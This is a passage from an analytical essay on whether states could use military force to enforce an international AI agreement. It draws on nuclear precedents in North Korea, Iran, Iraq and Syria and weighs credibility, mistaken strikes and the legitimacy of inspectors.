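Governments have had to decide before whether to use force to uphold a treaty. In 1994, after North Korea had turned inspectors away, the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, where the country made its plutonium. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a war might have killed hundreds of thousands of people, so the administration negotiated instead. North Korea froze the reactor for about eight years but secretly worked on enriching uranium in the meantime. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

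The Security Council then imposed sanctions on North Korea under Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues treat this as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, but accept that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American cyber sabotage among the measures governments have used against the country's nuclear programme, but the sabotage did not stop the programme either. North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017. Bombing its facilities now would risk a nuclear response as well as an artillery barrage.

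*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers some reassurance by noting that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, since even its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a government can own a bomb for decades without setting it off, while building a superintelligence would itself be fatal, according to the book.

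### Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz, and American bombers dropped their heaviest conventional bombs on the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. The strikes also targeted the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

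The bombing left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium uncertain. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. A bomb needs about 90%, and the 2015 deal had allowed 3.67%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. With further enrichment, this could be enough for up to ten weapons. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes. In November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they still did not know where the material was or what condition it was in. They had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

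JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, which relays an AP story, reports that Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the June war. Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Since the strikes they have visited Iran only once, in September 2026, when they went to the Bushehr power station. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

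The strikes did lasting damage. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). So the strikes have delayed work by at least 16 months at the sites that outsiders can watch. Inspectors can no longer find out whether Iran has been working somewhere else.

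The June 2025 operation against Iran did not stay limited. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck nuclear sites once more. Trump has long insisted that the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb, though he had declared the programme obliterated eight months before the war began. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports an American strike on an Iranian missile site on 17 November and attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait the next day. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the June 2025 strike as a precedent for limited enforcement, but the events that followed make it a much less reassuring one.

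Some differences between uranium and AI make an AI agreement easier to enforce by force. A frontier data centre is harder to bury than Fordow, and a country that cannot make advanced chips could not replace destroyed ones if suppliers refused to sell. But model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. A government that expected an attack could send them abroad in minutes, and bombing the data centre where it trained the model would not destroy those copies.

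Results elsewhere have also been mixed. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret weapons work, much of which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have ended that project.

### Whom force can reach

Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it. North Korea has them, and nobody has attacked it. A government comparing the two could conclude that a country risks attack while it is developing a weapon but is safe once it has one. In AI, the same reasoning would give a violator a reason to hurry and to hide its work, the two things a safety regime most needs to discourage.

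Nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others are allied to one of them. China could not bomb a data centre in Japan or Germany without risking war with the United States. Threats of force are most credible against a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, especially if the United States and China make them together. Such a country would also struggle to hide a large data centre or replace it quickly. Joint force is therefore a serious answer to the argument that a rogue state could make an agreement fail.

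Force is a poor answer when the defector is a major power. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres is a threat to risk nuclear war, and the target may doubt that anyone would carry it out. The strategy of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with quiet sabotage to avoid this, but that may only slow the project down.

States usually can't use military force against a small group because they don't know where it is, and once the authorities find it, they can send the police. If the host government refuses to act, the problem is again how to deal with a rogue state.

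### Mistakes and legitimacy

A state that uses force can be wrong about the facts. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. A state could make the same mistake about a data centre, because data centres look much alike from outside whatever they are used for. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones before attacking any, but Arnold doubts that either power could do this both accurately and in time.

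Using force can also undermine trust in the inspectors on whom a regime depends. Military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months. Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and a deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked. The United States has offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. These complaints would suit a government with something to hide, but other governments may also hesitate to admit inspectors whose reports could be used to choose targets.

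Enforcers may also lose other states' cooperation if they don't hold themselves to the same rules. Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has nuclear weapons, yet it bombed a member of the treaty for coming close to acquiring them. The MIRI draft is fairer on paper, since its limits bind the United States and China as strictly as anyone else, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons. In practice, the two powers could veto enforcement against themselves while bombing other countries. Smaller states might still obey out of fear, but they would have less reason to report violations or help track chips.

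Defenders of force answer that most of these dangers come from vagueness. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* urges governments to state clearly in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates and they never have to use it. Scher and colleagues add that a written rule can limit force as well as permit it, by requiring a stated purpose, a narrow target and conditions for stopping.

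Clear warnings help with one kind of mistake, in which a government does not believe the others will act. In 2012 President Obama said that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. Syria used them on a large scale the next year. Under the threat of American strikes, it then agreed to give up its declared stockpile, but it later used chemical weapons again. American presidents had also said for years that Iran must not have a bomb. Iran enriched uranium to just below weapons grade, which suggests that a clear line may keep a state from taking the last step but not the earlier ones.

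A warning does not reveal what is happening inside a data centre. But an innocent owner could switch off the suspect chips within hours and let inspectors confirm that they were off, an option that uranium does not offer. The owner would lose some business. If the parties agreed beforehand that a shutdown would suspend any attack, a mistaken strike would become much less likely. The arrangement would be hardest to use at a military site, where the owner might refuse to admit foreign inspectors even if the chips were doing nothing forbidden.
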